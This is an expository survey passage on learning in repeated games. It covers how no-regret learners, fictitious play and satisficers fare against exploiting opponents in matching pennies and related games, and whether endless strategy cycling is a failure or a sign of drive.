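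Staying at even odds would also have prevented the loss, since no strategy has a better worst case than an equilibrium strategy, as *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out. But a player has to know the game to find that strategy, and it may win less than another strategy would. Against an opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a player at even odds averages 0 a round, while one who always shows heads averages 0.2.

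Poker programs have exploited such weaknesses. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a method that begins with an approximate equilibrium strategy, records how the opponent plays, and models and exploits the opponent's deviations. The method earned significantly more than the equilibrium strategy did against weak programs in two-player limit Texas hold'em.

A no-regret learner gets most of this benefit without modeling the opponent. Freund and Schapire's bound guarantees that multiplicative weights, tuned for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, falls at most 0.024 a round short of the best fixed action on average. It therefore wins an average of at least 0.176 a round against the biased opponent and loses at most 0.024 against any opponent.

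The continuous learner does better still. The equation for ln[x(1 − x)] uses only the first player's learning rule, so it holds whatever the opponent does. If the first player starts at even odds, its total payoff is

−½ ln[4x(1 − x)],

which is never negative. No opponent can ever put this player behind, even one who knows its rule and sees its odds at every moment.

### What a predictable player loses

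Players who adjust in rounds lose that protection, because an opponent can act before they respond. How much they lose depends on the rule.

An agent using fictitious play can lose every round of matching pennies. More generally, *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (2021) shows that a player who knows the payoff matrix can earn more than its equilibrium payoff against such an agent.

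The exploiter may not need to know the payoffs. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) considers opponents who follow a deterministic rule from a known family, in a game where each pair of actions results in a win, a loss or a tie. The exploiter lists every combination of a rule and a possible payoff matrix, and predicts that the opponent will take the action most combinations imply. After each wrong prediction, the exploiter can discard at least half of the remaining combinations.

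With three actions per player, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, possible matrices. If the exploiter knows the opponent's rule but not which of six tie-breaking orders the opponent uses, there are 118,098 combinations of matrix and order, so the exploiter can make at most 16 wrong predictions, however long they play. The method is slow for larger games because there are 3^(n²) possible matrices when each player has n actions.

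A no-regret learner is much safer. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that in a constant-sum game, an exploiter's total after T rounds is at most vT plus an amount that becomes negligible per round. Their argument uses the exploiter's average strategy:

1. Some fixed reply to this average would have held the exploiter to at most v per round.
2. The learner does almost as well as its best fixed action in hindsight, so it does almost as well as this reply.
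3. The exploiter's gain above vT is therefore at most the learner's total regret.

That total can still be worth having. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives a simple way to collect it in matching pennies. The learner uses multiplicative weights with step size s and wants the coins to differ, while the exploiter wants them to match.

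- In the first round the learner has even odds. The exploiter shows tails and breaks even on average.
- The learner now favours heads, because heads would have beaten tails. With s = 0.1, it shows heads 55 per cent of the time.
- The exploiter shows heads and wins tanh(s), or about 0.1, on average.
- The learner has now seen each side once, so it returns to even odds, and the exploiter starts again.

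The exploiter earns about s/2 per round by alternating its coins. Assos and colleagues prove that in this game no plan can earn more than s/2.

Smaller steps reduce this loss but create another if the learner has bad actions to unlearn. In the version of matching pennies where the second player can also forfeit, suppose that player learns by multiplicative weights, starting with equal odds on its three actions. The first player can stay at even odds and collect about ln(3/2)/s while the learner gradually stops forfeiting.

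| Learner's step size | Loss from forfeiting too long | Loss to alternating coins in 10,000 rounds of ordinary matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 405 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 498 |

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend both kinds of exploitation to the follow-the-regularized-leader family. Against a fixed equilibrium strategy, the learner's loss is proportional to 1/s, where s is the step size, and to the number of its actions that are not best responses. In rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best response to the equilibrium strategy, so the exploiter gains nothing unless it alternates. A step size of order 1/√T balances the learner's two losses and limits their total to order √T.

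They also show that alternation works in nearly all large games with random payoffs, with a probability of about 99 per cent or more when each player has ten actions. Part of the remainder allows for games with an equilibrium in single actions, where the learner can settle. But the loss their theorem guarantees in a ten-by-ten game is less than a trillionth of sT, so the theorem establishes how the loss grows but not that it is large in practice. Their exploiter also knows the payoff matrix and the learner's rule, which few real opponents would.

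Much larger losses are possible outside zero-sum games. Deng and colleagues compare the exploiter's payoff with what it could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner best-respond. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs per round are equal in the long run. In some non-zero-sum games where the learner has three or more actions, an exploiter can beat the commitment payoff by a fixed amount per round against multiplicative weights and similar rules. A learner with no swap regret prevents this.

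A no-regret learner's own user may also do better by misleading it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, by Kolumbus and Nisan, gives an example in which a user earns 2 on average when the agent knows the true payoffs. If the user overstates one payoff, the agent mixes its actions, the other agent responds differently, and the user earns 3. That game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the theorem of Deng and colleagues rules out any lasting gain above the game's value if the other agent is a no-regret learner with its owner's true payoffs.

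### Three designs compared

An agent that always seeks improvement could be a maximiser of current gain, a no-regret learner or a satisficer. A simple example of each can play matching pennies as the first player, who wants the coins to match. The maximiser best-responds to the opponent's last coin by copying it. The no-regret learner uses multiplicative weights. The satisficer aspires to a payoff of 0, so it repeats a coin that has just won and picks at random after a loss.

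| First player | Average payoff against 60 per cent heads | Average payoff against an opponent who predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player (even odds) | 0 | 0 |
| Maximiser of current gain | 0.04 | −1 |
| No-regret learner, 10,000 rounds | At least 0.176 | At least −0.024 |
| Satisficer | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The satisficer does better than the maximiser in the last column only because its choice after a loss is unpredictable. After a win it repeats its coin, which the opponent can predict, so it loses the next round. If it switched after every loss instead of picking at random, it would always copy the opponent's last coin and lose every round, as the maximiser does.

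| Design | When it stops moving | What it guarantees | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of current gain | When no change would raise its payoff now | Nothing against an opponent who adapts | Losing every round to an opponent who predicts it |
| No-regret learner | In some games, though low regret never requires it | Nearly the value, and nearly the payoff of the best fixed action | Total losses of order √T to an opponent who models it |
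| Satisficer | When its payoff meets its aspiration | Nothing without extra safeguards | Accepting too little, or searching forever for too much |

Two satisficers whose aspirations add up to more than zero can never both be satisfied at once.

The first two designs can overlap. A replicator player always shifts towards actions with higher current payoffs, as a gradual maximiser would, yet its total regret stays bounded because its current odds depend on each action's total payoff so far. The player who copies the last coin responds to the same kind of incentive but forgets all earlier rounds.

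### Is cycling a failure?

Many researchers treat endless adjustment as a drawback. Biggar and colleagues note that game theorists and economists have proposed dozens of adjustment rules, often with the explicit goal of reaching Nash equilibrium, and they call it unfortunate that these rules fail in general games. A seminar talk, *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (2026), gives the usual argument for wanting equilibrium. If a pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, some player can do better by switching and eventually will, so only an equilibrium can last.

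This argument shows that players can't settle anywhere except at a Nash equilibrium, but not that they will settle at all. The talk itself lists stability as one of the problems with Nash equilibrium. Developers also have a practical reason to want convergence, because they usually keep only the final version of a program trained by self-play.

In *The Learning Approach to Games*, İşeri and Bayraktar (2026) imagine a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten opponents. A player who chooses all three actions with equal probability can't be exploited, but is very unlikely to win the tournament. To win, a player has to predict the others and mislead them. In a second example, a pursuer tries to catch an evader by choosing the same one of two states. The evader might visit one state more often to lure the pursuer there, and then switch. İşeri and Bayraktar conclude that trying to avoid convergence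 defines competition, and they call players whose behaviour converges cooperative, even if the cooperation is involuntary.

In the tournament example, the players aim to come first among eleven, not to earn the highest average payoff. That goal can reward a player for taking risks or for beating weak opponents by more than its rivals do. In the pursuit example, the lure works only if the pursuer follows it. A pursuer who keeps even odds loses nothing on average, whatever the evader tries. So the argument explains why players might leave equilibrium when they expect others to make mistakes, but not why they would leave when the opponent won't make any. "Cooperative" also doesn't quite fit two players at even odds, since neither can help the other.

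A third group keeps the mathematics of learning but changes its target. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) argues that Nash equilibria are fundamentally incomplete as a description of long-run play, and that allowing approximate equilibria doesn't fix this. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) discusses proposals to treat the long-run behaviour of natural learning rules as the "meaning of the game". The main candidate is a chain component, a set of strategies within which players can get from any point to any other by following the rule, if they may make arbitrarily small errors on the way. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) sets three tests for such a solution:

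- almost every starting point should lead to it, and play should then stay there;
- it should exist in every game;
- someone should be able to compute it efficiently.

Matching pennies shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Under the replicator dynamics, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium, and the equilibrium fails the first test. Tiny errors can carry the players from one circuit to the next, so the chain component consists of every possible pair of strategies. It passes the first test, but it predicts nothing because it rules out no pair. The equilibrium does give the centre of the circuits, the players' average strategies and their average payoff.

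The component is also fragile, since even slight forgetting by both players brings them to the equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* acknowledges that small changes can alter such sets and proposes a coarser description of the dynamics.

The critics have a stronger case when they argue that an equilibrium leaves out a lot about a game. Piliouras and colleagues prove that one can't tell from an interior equilibrium alone whether the players' interests are opposed or shared. For example, if both players of matching pennies won when the coins matched, choosing heads or tails with equal probability would still be an equilibrium. But players following replicator dynamics would almost always move away from it and end up both showing heads or both showing tails. Predicting what the players will do therefore requires the payoffs and the learning rule as well as the equilibrium.

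### When cycling pays better than equilibrium

No cycle can benefit both players of a zero-sum game, but in other games, removing a cycle might make everyone worse off.

*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies an uneven version of matching pennies among three players arranged in a circle, each with two actions. According to Ligett and Piliouras's (2011) summary, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, but natural regret-minimising rules lead to a cycle in which the players' total payoff is as high as possible. This total can exceed the equilibrium total by any factor, even in such a small game.

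The uneven version of Jordan's game that Hart and Mas-Colell used shows how this can happen. In it, heads against tails earns a, and tails against heads earns 1. If a is the same for everyone, each player at equilibrium shows heads with probability a/(1 + a) and earns a/(1 + a) on average, so together they earn less than 3. In the six-step cycle, the three coins are never all the same, so one player always earns a, another earns 1 and the third earns 0, for a total of a + 1.

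| a | Total payoff at equilibrium | Total payoff in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 101 |

At equilibrium, the players randomise independently. When a is large, they nearly always show heads, so they usually match and earn nothing. In the cycle, each player switches in response to the others' coins, which keeps the players out of the two worst outcomes. They take turns earning the large payoff without having agreed to.

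### Motion without a drive

The models don't support reading endless adjustment as a sign that a player is driven to want more. Whether it keeps adjusting depends on its learning rule, the game and the target it judges its payoffs against, and changing any one of these can stop it. Replicator players settle in matching pennies if they forget old payoffs. Even without forgetting, they settle in a game whose only equilibrium has each player choosing a single action. A win-stay, lose-shift player stops switching if its target, or aspiration, drops from 0 to −1.

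The urge to act in these models is just a tendency to change strategy under certain conditions. It can belong to a population rather than an individual, as in side-blotched lizards, which cycle only as a population. The cycling doesn't require desire, since a frictionless weight on a spring moves in the same way.

A player that stops adjusting is not necessarily content, because a network can stop learning even when a larger change to its weights would still raise its payoff. Agents with very different inner workings can cycle through the same strategies, so an observer would need evidence about what produces an agent's behaviour to find out whether it has something like a drive.
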